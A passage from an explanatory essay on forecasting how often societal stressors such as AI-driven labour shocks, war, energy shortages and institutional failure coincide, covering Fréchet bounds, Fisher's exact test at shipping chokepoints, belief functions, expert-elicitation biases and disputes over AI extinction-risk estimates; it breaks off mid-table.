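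The survey allows a rough estimate of the size of the effect. The median economist expected participation in 2030 to be 61.5% if AI progress is slow and 59.3% if it is rapid. A power shortage that turned rapid progress into slow progress would therefore keep participation about 2.2 points higher. That is less than half the 5 points used to define a labour shock, but it could still prevent some shocks that would otherwise just pass the threshold. Karger and colleagues caution that worlds with slow and rapid progress would probably differ in other ways, so not all of the 2.2 points would be due to AI.

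Other effects work in the opposite direction. Factories that lose power send workers home. Rainey credits investment in AI with helping US manufacturing add 13,000 jobs in November 2026, and some of those jobs would disappear if a power shortage stopped companies from building data centres. Rapid AI progress, the common driver in the earlier example, could also raise the chance of both stressors.

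Which effect is larger probably depends on whether the cuts fall mainly on data centres or on everyone. Without evidence on how a government would ration electricity, a range for the factor should include values above and below 1.

### War, fuel and the courts

War can cause energy shortages by destroying power stations or cutting off fuel. *Systemic impacts of disruptions at maritime chokepoints* (Verschuur, Lumma and Hall, 2025) reports that about 21% of the petroleum the world consumes passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Ships have no other sea route out of the Persian Gulf. War also makes shipping more expensive. After Russia invaded Ukraine, insurance rates for ships crossing the Black Sea rose to between 1% and 3%, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% in areas with a lot of piracy.

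A rise in fuel prices does not necessarily cause power cuts. A country that generates electricity from imported gas is much more exposed than one that relies on its own gas, coal, nuclear or renewable power. A distant war could cause an energy shortage without counting as a conflict for the country in the example. This would raise the marginal probability of a shortage but not the joint probability of a shortage and a conflict. The link between conflict and shortages is almost certainly positive for a war that reaches the country's own power stations or fuel supplies, but may be close to zero for a war that its forces fight abroad.

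The link between conflict and institutional failure is harder to judge. Governments at war often postpone elections, censor the press and detain people without trial, but an outside threat can also unite a country behind its institutions. Part of any correlation may come from how researchers measure the rule of law. The World Justice Project's Rule of Law Index includes an order and security score that depends partly on how well a country limits civil conflict. A war that spread to a country's own cities could lower that score even if the courts worked as well as before. The forecaster could avoid this by removing that component from the index.

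Weak institutions can both cause power cuts and result from them. In South Africa, corruption and neglected maintenance at Eskom, the state power company, contributed to blackouts that damaged trust in the government. But one case can't show how often either effect occurs.

Comparing countries would overstate the correlation the forecaster needs. Countries with weak courts probably have more blackouts and wars than countries with strong ones, but the running example already treats a country's existing weakness as background. A forecaster who took the factor from a comparison between countries would therefore count that weakness twice.

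### Testing for dependence at 24 chokepoints

Verschuur and colleagues ran one of the few direct tests of whether different kinds of conflict occur together. They studied 24 narrow passages on the world's shipping routes, including the Suez Canal and the Taiwan Strait, and eight hazards that could disrupt them: piracy, armed conflict within a state, terrorism, conflict between states, accidents that block the channel, cyclones, drought and earthquakes. For each hazard at each passage, they estimated the trade that it would disrupt in an average year:

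expected trade disrupted = annual probability × trade per day × share of trade blocked × days of disruption

For example, they assumed that a major armed conflict nearby would stop 20% of trade for ten days, the equivalent of two days' trade. The 2023–24 drought at the Panama Canal cut traffic by a third for 250 days, the equivalent of about 83 days' trade. If a drought like that happens once in 40 years, it disrupts an average of about two days' trade a year. Across all hazards and passages, the expected disruption is $192 billion of trade a year, or 0.77% of world trade. Most of that trade would arrive late or by another route, so the expected economic loss is much smaller, at $10.7 billion a year plus $3.4 billion from higher freight rates.

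The researchers describe the hazards behind the total as mutually exclusive in one place and as independent in another, but expected losses can be added without either assumption. The main problem is counting the same cargo twice. A ship from China to the Netherlands passes through six of the chokepoints, and on average each dollar of sea trade passes through 1.8 of them. If the Suez Canal and the Bab el-Mandeb Strait, at the other end of the Red Sea, closed together, the sum would count the same delayed ship at both. However, joint closures could make the economic loss larger if they blocked the routes ships would use as detours.

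To see how often hazards coincide, the researchers marked each year at each chokepoint as having a hazard or not, then applied Fisher's exact test. A made-up 30-year record shows how the method works.

| Years | Terrorist attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed conflict | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| No armed conflict | 2 | 22 | 24 |
| Total | 5 | 25 | 30 |

If the two hazards were independent, we would expect one year with both (6 × 5 / 30), but there were three. The test keeps the totals fixed and calculates how often chance alone would produce an overlap of three or more years. Five attack years can be placed among 30 years in 142,506 ways, and 5,886 of these put at least three in the six conflict years. This gives a p-value of 4.1%, just below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. With two shared years instead of three, it would be 25%. The test is called exact because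 it counts every arrangement, while common alternatives use approximations that fail when the numbers are this small.

Verschuur and colleagues tested all six pairings of piracy, armed conflict, terrorism and interstate conflict at each of 24 chokepoints, for a total of 144 tests. They counted a pair as linked if the p-value was below 5% and both hazards occurred in at least two of the same years. Only three results met both criteria, all between armed conflict and terrorism, at the Bab el-Mandeb, Bosporus and Lombok straits. The researchers then ran 4,416 tests between hazards at different chokepoints, this time requiring at least five shared years. Seven results met the criteria, and six of those involved piracy.

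At a 5% limit, as many as seven of the 144 tests and 221 of the 4,416 could pass by chance. The researchers describe no correction for this. The number of false positives should be lower, because the extra rule about shared years removes many of them and Fisher's test gives fewer than the limit allows when events are rare. But the three links they found are not strong evidence on their own. A standard correction for 144 tests would lower the limit to about 0.035%, and in the invented record only an overlap in all five attack years would pass.

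The link between armed conflict and terrorism may also be partly due to overlapping definitions. The conflict data include attacks by organised groups on civilians that killed at least ten people, and the terrorism data include bombings that killed more than five. One large bombing could therefore appear in both. The researchers suggest instead that one kind of violence was a response to the other, which is also possible.

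Concluding that the other 141 pairs are independent would be an even bigger mistake. The data contain 39 major terrorist attacks in half a century across the 24 chokepoints combined, an average of fewer than two each. The test counted a link only if both hazards occurred in the same year at least twice, so it could not find one where either hazard had occurred once or never. Even with the fuller record in the table, the test would usually miss a strong link. If armed conflict and terrorism coincided twice as often as independence implies, only about 29% of such 30-year records would give a significant result.

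The test also treats years as interchangeable. If piracy rose around the world for a few years and then fell, attacks at distant straits would tend to occur in the same years even if no attack encouraged another. Verschuur and colleagues suggest that attacks in one place may prompt attempts elsewhere, but better reporting or a worldwide rise in piracy could produce the same result. The test would count a war in December and an attack the following January as not overlapping.

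The evidence on cyclones is much clearer, because the researchers could simulate 10,000 years of them. About 40% of the cyclones that closed a chokepoint closed more than one. No comparable simulator exists for wars or labour shocks.

### The six pairs

The confidence levels in this table refer to the sign of each link. None of the evidence is good enough to determine the size of a likelihood multiplication factor.

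| Pair | Likely sign | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour shock and institutional failure | Positive | Far-right parties gained after financial crises, but not after other economic shocks | Low to moderate |
| Labour shock and conflict | Unclear | An early link between income and civil war failed in newer data, and the studies don't cover wars between states | Very low |
| Labour shock and energy shortage | Either | Economists expect energy limits to slow AI's effects, but blackouts also cost jobs | Low |
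| Conflict and energy shortage | Positive if the war reaches the country's power or fuel supplies | Direct physical mechanism, with heavy dependence on routes such as the Strait of Hormuz | Moderate to high for such wars, low for others |
| Conflict and institutional failure | Probably positive | Plausible mechanisms in both directions, and some overlap in how indices measure the two | Low |
| Energy shortage and institutional failure | Probably positive | Individual cases such as South Africa | Low |

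## Bounds that hold whatever the dependence

The evidence on the six pairs shows at best whether each link is positive or negative, not how strong it is. But the marginal probabilities alone set limits that hold whatever the dependence. In the running example, the chance of at least one stressor must be between 30% and 85%, and the chance of all four between 0% and 10%. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds.

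### Where the limits come from

If 20 of 100 possible futures have a labour shock and 30 have institutional failure, at most 20 can have both, because only 20 have a labour shock. There may also be none with both, since the two groups add up to only 50 futures. Two groups must overlap only when they add up to more than 100. For example, 80 futures have no labour shock and 70 have no institutional failure. Those groups add up to 150, so at least 50 futures must have neither.

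The same reasoning works for any number of events, n:

largest marginal ≤ P(at least one) ≤ sum of the marginals (or 1, if the sum is higher)

sum of the marginals − (n − 1) (or 0, if this is negative) ≤ P(all n) ≤ smallest marginal

The chance of at least one stressor is between 30% and 85%. It is 30% if the other three occur only in decades that also have institutional failure, and 85% if no two stressors ever occur in the same decade. The simple sum is therefore a valid upper limit, though a bad estimate. All four stressors can occur together in at most 10% of decades, because conflict occurs in only 10%. Assuming independence puts the chance of all four at 0.15%, very close to the bottom of the possible range of 0% to 10%.

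### One judgement about a pair

A range of 30% to 85% is too wide for most purposes, but a single judgement can narrow it a lot. Suppose a panel of experts puts the probability that a labour shock and institutional failure both happen at 7.2%. The probability that at least one of them happens is then 42.8%, as in the earlier worked example.

The lower limit for all four stressors is now 42.8%, which is the actual probability if conflicts and energy shortages happen only in futures already counted in that figure. The upper limit is 42.8% + 10% + 25%, or 77.8%, which is the actual probability if they happen only in other futures and never together. The range has shrunk from 55 percentage points to 35.

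Knowing the joint probability of some pairs narrows the range much less. If the panel had instead put the joint probability of a labour shock and conflict at 2.4%, the range would be 30% to 82.6%. The lower limit wouldn't change, because the 27.6% of futures with a labour shock, conflict or both could all also have institutional failure.

### Many judgements at once

With several judgements, it is easier to find the limits by computer using linear programming, a standard method for maximising or minimising a sum under constraints that are also sums. The unknowns are the probabilities of the sixteen combinations of stressors, which cannot be negative and must add up to 100%. The eight with a labour shock must add up to 20%, and so on for the other marginals. The four with both a labour shock and institutional failure must add up to 7.2%. The program then finds the highest and lowest possible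 total for the fifteen combinations with at least one stressor.

It can do the same for the probability of serious harm, using the earlier illustrative figures (1% with no stressor, 4% with one, 15% with two and 40% with three or four). In the third row of the table, the forecaster also supplies the other five joint probabilities, each calculated as if that pair were independent.

| What the forecaster specifies | At least one stressor | All four | Serious harm |
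|---|---|---|---|
| Marginals only | 30–85% | 0–10% | 3.6–11.8% |
| Marginals and one pair (7.2%) | 42.8–77.8% | 0–7.2% | 4.1–9.3% |
| Marginals and all six pairs | 57.8–67.3% | 0–2% | 5.3–6.2% |
| Full independence | 62.2% | 0.15% | 5.8% |

Knowing how often each of the six pairs of stressors occurs together still leaves a range, because it doesn't determine how often three or four occur together. But for serious harm, that range is less than one percentage point wide, far narrower than the uncertainty about the harm figures.

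The upper limits in different columns can't all be reached at once, so reporting them together as "the worst case" is a mistake. When only the marginals are known, the chance of at least one stressor is highest (85%) if the stressors never coincide, but the chance of serious harm is then at its lowest (3.6%).

A judgement can be a range. "Between 4.8% and 12%" becomes two constraints, and for the labour shock and institutional failure it puts the probability of at least one stressor between 38% and 80.2%. A judgement can also be a conditional probability, such as "36% given a labour shock", since that fixes the joint probability.

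The program also detects judgements that contradict one another. Suppose experts say that institutional failure coincides with a labour shock in 15% of futures and with an energy shortage in 20%, and that labour shocks and energy shortages never coincide. Each statement is possible alone, but together they require institutional failure in at least 35% of futures. Its marginal probability is 30%, so the program has no solution.

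The main practical limit is size. Ten stressors give 1,024 unknowns, which ordinary software handles easily, but twenty give more than a million.

### Ord's three cases

Toby Ord suggests a simpler check in *The Precipice*. *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of critical notes on the book, describes it as assuming that the risks are independent, then fully correlated, then fully anti-correlated, and seeing how the results change. In the running example, the probability that at least one stressor occurs is 62.2% if the stressors are independent, 30% if they are fully correlated, and 85% if they are fully anti-correlated. The last two figures are the Fréchet bounds.

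For the next century, Ord estimates the risk at about 1 in 10 for unaligned AI, 1 in 30 each for engineered pandemics and unforeseen man-made risks, 1 in 50 for other man-made risks, and 1 in 1,000 or less for each of the others. The total is 10% if the risks are fully correlated, 17.8% if they are independent, and 19% if they never overlap. Ord puts the total at about one in six, or 16.7%. He expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks", which would put the total a little below the independent figure, but 17.8% also rounds to one in six.

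A single total makes sense for Ord because he is counting existential catastrophes. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains that people can compare such risks by probability alone if they assume all existential catastrophes are about equally bad. The four stressors here are not equally bad, so the table's harm column matters more than its first column.

Dependence changes Ord's total by less than a factor of two, but his estimates of the individual risks are much more uncertain. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower", and finds even that surprisingly confident. If every estimate were off by a factor of 3 in the same direction, the total could be as low as 3.3% or as high as 57%. For Ord's list, better estimates of the individual risks would therefore improve the total more than better estimates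 of their correlations.

The correlations matter more for deciding which risk to reduce. In the running example, preventing every labour shock would cut the chance of a labour shock or institutional failure by 20 percentage points if the two never coincide and by 14 if they are independent. If labour shocks happen only alongside institutional failure, it would not reduce that chance at all, assuming that preventing the shock doesn't prevent the failure.

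People find such problems hard even when the risks are independent. Adam Elga, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths asked participants to divide a budget among several independent existential risks. The chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each one. If those chances are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% gives an overall chance of 3.6%, while raising the second to 80% gives only 3.2%. Participants spread their money more evenly than was optimal.

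In a discussion of the experiment, Elga agreed with a commenter that this effect is small when every risk is small, and noted that Ord makes the same point in an appendix. With survival chances of 90% and 99%, a small improvement to the first is worth only 10% more than the same improvement to the second. But this assumes the risks are independent. If two risks always occur together, removing one does not improve the chance of survival, even if each risk is only 1%.

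Ord's three cases can also miss the worst one. If the stressors in the running example are as correlated as their marginals allow, the chance of serious harm is about 9.7%, but linear programming finds a joint distribution with the same marginals that gives 11.8%. The invented harm figures rise steeply up to three stressors and then stop rising, so the risk is highest when stressors occur in threes. Full correlation puts some of the probability on futures with four stressors, where the fourth adds no harm.

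### Probability boxes

So far the bounds apply to a single event. A probability box, or p-box, does the same for a quantity, such as the number of jobs lost, by giving an upper and a lower limit on the chance of exceeding each value. For the number of stressors in the decade, the limits are:

| Number of stressors | Lowest | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 30% | 62.2% | 85% |
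| At least two | 0% | 19.8% | 42.5% |
| At least three | 0% | 2.9% | 27.5% |
| All four | 0% | 0.15% | 10% |

A p-box is useful when harm depends on the size of some quantity and the forecaster doesn't want to assume a distribution for it. But it discards some information. The four figures in the last column add up to 1.65, which would be the average number of stressors if a distribution reached all four at once. The marginals fix that average at 0.85, so no distribution can follow the whole upper edge. An analyst who needs the probability of serious harm should calculate bounds on it directly from the sixteen combinations.

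### Belief and Plausibility

The Fréchet bounds assume the marginals are known, but the 30% for institutional failure has little evidence behind it. Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single probability hides this kind of ignorance. The paper recommends reporting belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an event, and plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

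In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the other three. Your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too. Someone who insists on a probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the sides you have seen.

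Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as a triplet of numbers that add up to one: certainty for, certainty against and ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is the first number, Plausibility is the first plus the third, and Lohn calculates the probability as the first divided by the sum of the first two.

This allows two people to state the same probability and mean very different things. In a study that Lohn discusses, a group of people concerned about AI put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 25%. That 25% could stand for [0.25, 0.75, 0], from someone who thinks they know everything relevant, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], from someone with almost no evidence either way. Plausibility is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second. A sceptical group gave 0.1%, 250 times lower. Lohn shows that the two groups could still have the same Belief in extinction and disagree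 only about the evidence against it, but nobody asked them about this, so we don't know whether they did.

The distinction is useful, and policymakers could easily follow Lohn's recommendation to also ask how strong the evidence for a risk is and how strong the evidence against it is. The conversion to a probability is less convincing, because it assumes that what you haven't seen resembles what you have. If you thought each unseen side of the die was as likely as not to have a star, your probability would be 5/12. On the same assumption, the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] would give almost 50% rather than 25%.

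### Combining sources that conflict

Problems arise when an analyst combines several experts' estimates. Lohn takes one expert who is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another who is 20% certain, and interprets the remaining 85% and 80% in different ways.

If the remainder is ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe, and the combined Belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8, or 32%. If the experts instead assign it to "no catastrophe", they partly contradict each other, and the conflict is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2, or 29%. Dempster's rule removes this 29% and scales up the rest to total 100%, while Yager's rule counts it as ignorance.

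| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Certainty against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
| Certainty against, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |

So the same two opening statements can produce a Belief from 3% to 32%. Dempster's rule can give a Plausibility of 4.2%, well below what either expert said. For this reason, Lohn warns against always reading Belief and Plausibility as lower and upper limits on a probability.

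The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, whom Lohn cites on paradoxical results. Suppose one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and gives a brain tumour 1%, while another is 99% sure of concussion and also gives a tumour 1%. Dempster's rule removes the conflict between them and makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis they share. Yager's rule gives the tumour 0.01% and assigns the rest to ignorance, which is more sensible but gives the patient almost no information.

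Both rules also assume that the experts are independent sources, so they can double count evidence that the experts share. Ten experts who are each 15% certain of a catastrophe and otherwise ignorant have a combined Belief of 80%, which is absurd if all ten read the same three papers. For such cases, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which raises each expert's figure to a power and multiplies the results, with the powers chosen so that the combined figure lies between the experts' views. It would leave the ten experts at 15%. But the analyst has to know how much the experts' evidence overlaps before choosing a method, and finding that out is often the hardest part.

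These rules combine opinions about one event, so none of them deals with dependence between stressors. The forecaster could put the results into the Fréchet bounds, but the range soon becomes too wide to be useful. For example, triplets of [0.10, 0.40, 0.50] for a labour shock and [0.06, 0.14, 0.80] for institutional failure would match the 20% and 30% under Lohn's formula. If we treat Belief and Plausibility as limits on the marginals, the chance that at least one of the two occurs is between 10% and 100%.

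### Wrong marginals and missing events

Fréchet bounds hold whatever the dependence, but only if the marginals are right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the improbable*, point out that a very low probability is suspect if the argument behind it has a much larger chance of being flawed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the reasoning behind the four marginals is wrong, in which case the true probabilities could be anything. The range for at least one stressor widens only slightly, from 30–85% to 27–86.5%, but the upper limit for all four nearly doubles, from 10% to 19%. Independence gives 0.15% for all four, but the true figure could be as high as 10.1% even if independence holds whenever the reasoning is sound.

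In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) goes further and argues that unknown possibilities can rule out giving even a range. He criticizes a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if four layers of protection all fail: a technical barrier to very powerful AI, a ban on it, alignment and oversight. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing given that the previous ones failed, the chance of disaster is 6.25%.

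Grossi first objects that the last 50%, the chance that oversight fails, is too low. Some methods of oversight would rely on aligned AI, so they would be unavailable once alignment has failed. Allowing for this raises that chance to 75% and the chance of disaster to 9.4%. If other methods depend on a successful ban, the chance of disaster rises to 10.4%. These figures treat each type of oversight as equally likely, a principle that Grossi admits is controversial, but the direction of the correction seems right.

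Grossi then adds a catch-all layer for ways of surviving that nobody has thought of. Giving it a 50% chance of failure halves the chance of disaster from the original 6.25% to 3.1%. If the layer contains four separate ways of surviving, each with a 50% chance of failure, the figure falls to 0.39%. Since we can't know how many there are, he concludes that we can't sensibly put a number or range on the chance of disaster.

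An extra layer of protection can only lower the chance that every layer fails, so 6.25% is still an upper limit if the four original estimates are right. A fifth stressor could push the chance of at least one occurring above 85%, but never below 30%, because an extra stressor can only raise that chance. In both cases the forecaster loses only one end of the range, and the other may be the one that matters.

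### When a range is enough

Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. Suppose a government would set up an emergency fund if the chance of at least one stressor were above 25%. The marginals alone are enough to decide this, because the lowest possible figure is 30%, so further research on dependence would be a waste of money. If the government would instead act on a chance of serious harm above 5%, the marginals aren't enough, because they give a range of 3.6–11.8%. Adding the one pair narrows the range to 4.1–9.3%, which still includes 5%. Adding all six pairs narrows it to 5.3–6.2%, which is entirely above the threshold.

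But that last range treats five pairs as exactly independent, and the evidence doesn't justify such precision. If each of the six joint probabilities could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2 times its value under independence, the range for serious harm is 4.8% to 8.7%, which again includes the 5% threshold. The forecaster can rerun the program with a narrower range for one pair at a time to see which pair is most worth studying.

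Bounds are least useful for rare combinations. A range of 0% to 10% for the probability that all four stressors occur together includes both a risk that a government could ignore and one that should dominate its planning. The range also does not distinguish plausible kinds of dependence from those nobody believes in, such as one where the four stressors never coincide.

This is a good reason to give a single probability as well. A government choosing between two programmes has to weigh the possibilities, and if the forecaster doesn't do it, someone who knows less will. Single probabilities are also easier to check against events, whereas a range of 0% to 100% can never be wrong. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord says that some people avoid numbers because they prefer to stay vague, but that he would "love to be pinned down" so that others can improve on his figures. Lohn doesn't want to abolish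 probabilities either, and concedes that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate because analysts have less practice with them.

A forecaster can give 5.8% as her probability of serious harm and add that the marginal probabilities alone allow anything from 3.6% to 11.8%. She has still committed to a specific estimate, and readers can see how much of it comes from her assumptions about dependence.

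## Asking people and language models for conditional probabilities

When there is too little data to measure how strongly two stressors depend on each other, a forecaster has to ask people. *Sequential refined partitioning for probabilistic dependence assessment* (Werner, 2018) calls structured expert judgement the most sensible solution when data are missing and independence can't simply be assumed. But the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

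### Four ways to ask about one link

The forecaster could ask an expert for the joint probability of the labour shock and institutional failure (7.2% in the illustrative example), or for the conditional probability of institutional failure given a labour shock. She could also ask about the quantities behind the two events, the largest fall in employment and the largest lasting fall in the rule-of-law score. The expert could give a correlation coefficient for them, from −1 to 1, or the probability that both falls are on the same side of their medians (both worse than the middle estimate or both better).

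| What the expert estimates | If independent | With the illustrative link |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional failure given a labour shock | 30% | 36% |
| Both events | 6% | 7.2% |
| Correlation between the two falls | 0 | about 0.12 |
| Both falls on the same side of their medians | 50% | about 54% |

The last two rows assume that the falls follow a joint normal distribution, a bell curve in two dimensions. The medians question is easy to understand, and its answer is always 50% if the falls are independent. But an expert who rounds 54% to 50% implies that there is no link, and one who rounds it to 60% implies a 46% chance of institutional failure given a labour shock. The question also mostly concerns ordinary decades, so it could miss a link that appears only in severe ones.

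Clemen, Fischer and Winkler compared six methods in 2000, using MBA students and familiar pairs such as height and weight. Asking directly for a correlation worked well. Asking for conditional probabilities ranked fourth for accuracy and often produced answers that contradicted one another. Asking for joint probabilities was the least accurate method.

Other tests have produced different results. Gokhale and Press concluded in 1982 that even trained statisticians struggle to judge correlations, including from scatterplots. In 2013, Morales Nápoles, Hanea and Worm asked 14 experts about air pollution in Alabama. Asking for correlations worked better on one version of the problem, but asking for conditional probabilities worked better on average, so the researchers drew no firm conclusion. Hanea and colleagues still call for larger experiments that others can replicate.

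Conditional probabilities are probably the best choice for the four stressors, even though they worked poorly with the students. Skill at judging familiar correlations may not carry over to labour shocks, because nobody has seen many of them, whereas people have seen thousands of tall and short adults. "Correlation" is also ambiguous here, since the same 7.2% implies a correlation of 0.12 between the two falls but only about 0.07 between the yes-or-no events. The contradictions can be fixed. Moskowitz and Sarin found in 1983 that people did much better when they could see a table of the joint probabilities.

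### Parts that add up to more than the whole

In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A more detailed description of the same event usually gets a higher probability. This tendency, called the unpacking effect, matters whenever a forecaster splits a risk into parts.

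Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, had 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about the same 67-year-old man with a heart attack and each estimate the chance of one of four outcomes. On average they gave 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years. The four outcomes cover every possibility and can't overlap, so the probabilities should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%.

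The physicians were not simply overestimating the probability of whatever they were asked about. When Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the chance that the same patient would survive his hospital stay and another group for the chance that he would die, the average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. People seem to neglect alternatives that a question doesn't name, which isn't a problem when there are only two outcomes.

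Making the answers add up to 100% doesn't solve the problem. In another experiment, 59 hospital doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain and had to divide 100% among the possible diagnoses. Half saw a list of two diseases and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The others saw a list that named three more diseases, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, got an average of 31% from the first group and 16% from the second.

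A forecaster who lists five ways a war could start but only one way the courts could fail will probably get too high a probability for war. She should describe all the stressors in similar detail. She should also ask for frequencies ("in how many of 1,000 futures?"), because Tversky and Koehler found the effect weaker for frequencies than for probabilities.

### Long chains of steps

Splitting an event into steps that must all happen tends to push the estimate down instead. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, named this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example was an estimate by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the 2016 Republican nomination and gave each about a 50% chance, for a product of 1.6%. According to *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed four stages by late March, and prediction markets gave him a 75% chance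 of the nomination, compared with the 25% implied by two more stages at 50% each.

On this account, the forecaster's mistake was to keep the same view of Trump at every stage. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the chance of passing the fifth should be higher. Small underestimates also build up. Putting each of ten steps at 90% instead of 95% lowers the estimated chance that all ten happen from 60% to 35%.

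Critics of the label "multiple stage fallacy" reply that multiplying conditional probabilities is simply correct. They say the real errors are failing to update after each step and treating optional steps as necessary, and that anyone alleging the fallacy should say which step is wrong. Jeff Kaufman, whose own estimate Yudkowsky had criticised, responded in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). One reader who sided with Kaufman complained that the criticism relied on insinuation, since none of the supposed errors was obvious. That complaint seems fair, because some events really are unlikely, and even *Multiple Stage Fallacy* accepts that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance at the start.

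*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which someone lists many alternative routes to an event and slightly overestimates the probability of each. If ten independent routes each have a 1% chance, the chance of at least one is about 10%, but estimating each at 2% raises the total to about 18%.

People tend to overestimate a joint probability when they estimate it directly, so it helps to ask for the conditional probabilities as well. Suppose a forecaster's direct answer for all four stressors is 3%, but her conditional probabilities multiply to 0.4%. She would do better to revisit each conditional probability, imagining a country where the earlier stressors have already happened, than to average the two answers, which would hide the disagreement.

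### Choosing questions with conditional trees

Most forecasters can't estimate every conditional probability, so they need to know which ones matter. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) at the Forecasting Research Institute developed a method for finding them. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, then named events that were at least 10% likely and would change that estimate a lot. The team turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical of the risk, spent about a minute on each question, and later about 20 minutes on each of the 13 that passed this filter.

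The researchers scored each question by how much of a person's uncertainty about extinction its answer would remove on average. An event scores well only if it is reasonably likely and would change the estimate. In the running example, learning whether a labour shock happens would remove 0.3% of the uncertainty about institutional failure, because the estimate would move only from 30% to either 36% or 28.5%.

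Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews scored nine times as high on average as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. The difference was statistically significant, but the platform questions were a weak baseline because they weren't chosen for their relevance to extinction. The highest-scoring 2030 question was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of services and institutions such as bank accounts, elections or housing. It scored 3.55%, almost entirely because of one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that forecaster, the score would be about 0.5%.

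The same answer shows why it's dangerous to average conditional probabilities. The group gave the event a 16% chance on average and said it would multiply their risk estimates by 13.4 on average. Together, these figures would make the chance of both the event and extinction happening more than twice the chance of extinction, which is impossible. The survey had checked each person's answers for this mistake. The contradiction appears only when the averages are combined, because the 13.4 comes mostly from someone who thinks the event very unlikely, while the 16% comes mostly from everyone else.

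McCaslin and colleagues also asked for a full joint distribution. Seven of the superforecasters estimated the probability of each of the 16 combinations of four events, and the risk of extinction in each. The form made the 16 probabilities add up to 100% and showed each person the overall risk that their answers implied. The group's estimate of extinction risk would rise to 10.7 times its starting value if all four events happened, and fall to 0.3 times that value if none did. Two of the events were cheap, feasible extinction-level pathogens and an AI accident that kills over a million people and prompts no effective response. The group gave a 2.8% chance that both would happen, but futures with both account for about 19% of the total extinction risk.

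The group's overall estimate was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey several months earlier. Two people had raised their estimates about fourfold, perhaps because of events in between or because working through scenarios made extinction seem more likely, as the unpacking effect would predict. Those two changes can explain a rise to at most about 0.8%. The rest of the increase probably arose because the researchers averaged the scenario probabilities separately from the risks within scenarios.

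Eight people are too few to rank the questions, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The first filter also worked badly for the experts, whose colleagues stood in for them at that stage. A question picked at random from those the stand-ins and superforecasters had rated poorly came second among the experts' 2030 questions. The biggest uncertainty is whether people will change their minds as they predict, which nobody can check until the questions resolve. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast extinction with and without four of the events, but only one branch of each pair will happen.

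Conditional questions may also fail to explain disagreements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two sides worked together to find questions whose answers would change their forecasts. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting* objects that people who disagree often see the world differently, so a shared list of questions may leave out what each side cares about most.

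### The "Dissolving AI Risk" dispute

*Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the philanthropic Future Fund, shows the danger of separating one person's answers from one another. It surveyed 42 people on the steps in Carlsmith's model of AI catastrophe. Simple summaries of the answers gave a risk of roughly 10% to 50%. The essay then treated the spread of answers to each step as a distribution, repeatedly drew a value from each distribution, and multiplied the values. The headline result was a risk of 1.6%, with a better than even chance that the true risk is below 3%.

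The explanation offered for the low figure is that one low number in the chain makes the whole product low. When the estimate for each step is drawn independently, an optimist's 5% for one step can be multiplied by a pessimist's 90% for the next.

Critics object that people who are optimistic about one step tend to be optimistic about the others. In the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers, 13 of the 15 correlations between pairs of his six steps were positive. One critic calculated that if each sign were a coin toss, the probability of two or fewer negative correlations would be 0.4%. That calculation overstates the evidence, because the 15 correlations come from the same few people and aren't independent, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss.

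An invented survey shows how much this matters. An optimist gives each of three steps a 10% chance, and a pessimist gives each 90%.

| How the answers are combined | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers stay together | 36.5% | 4.9% |
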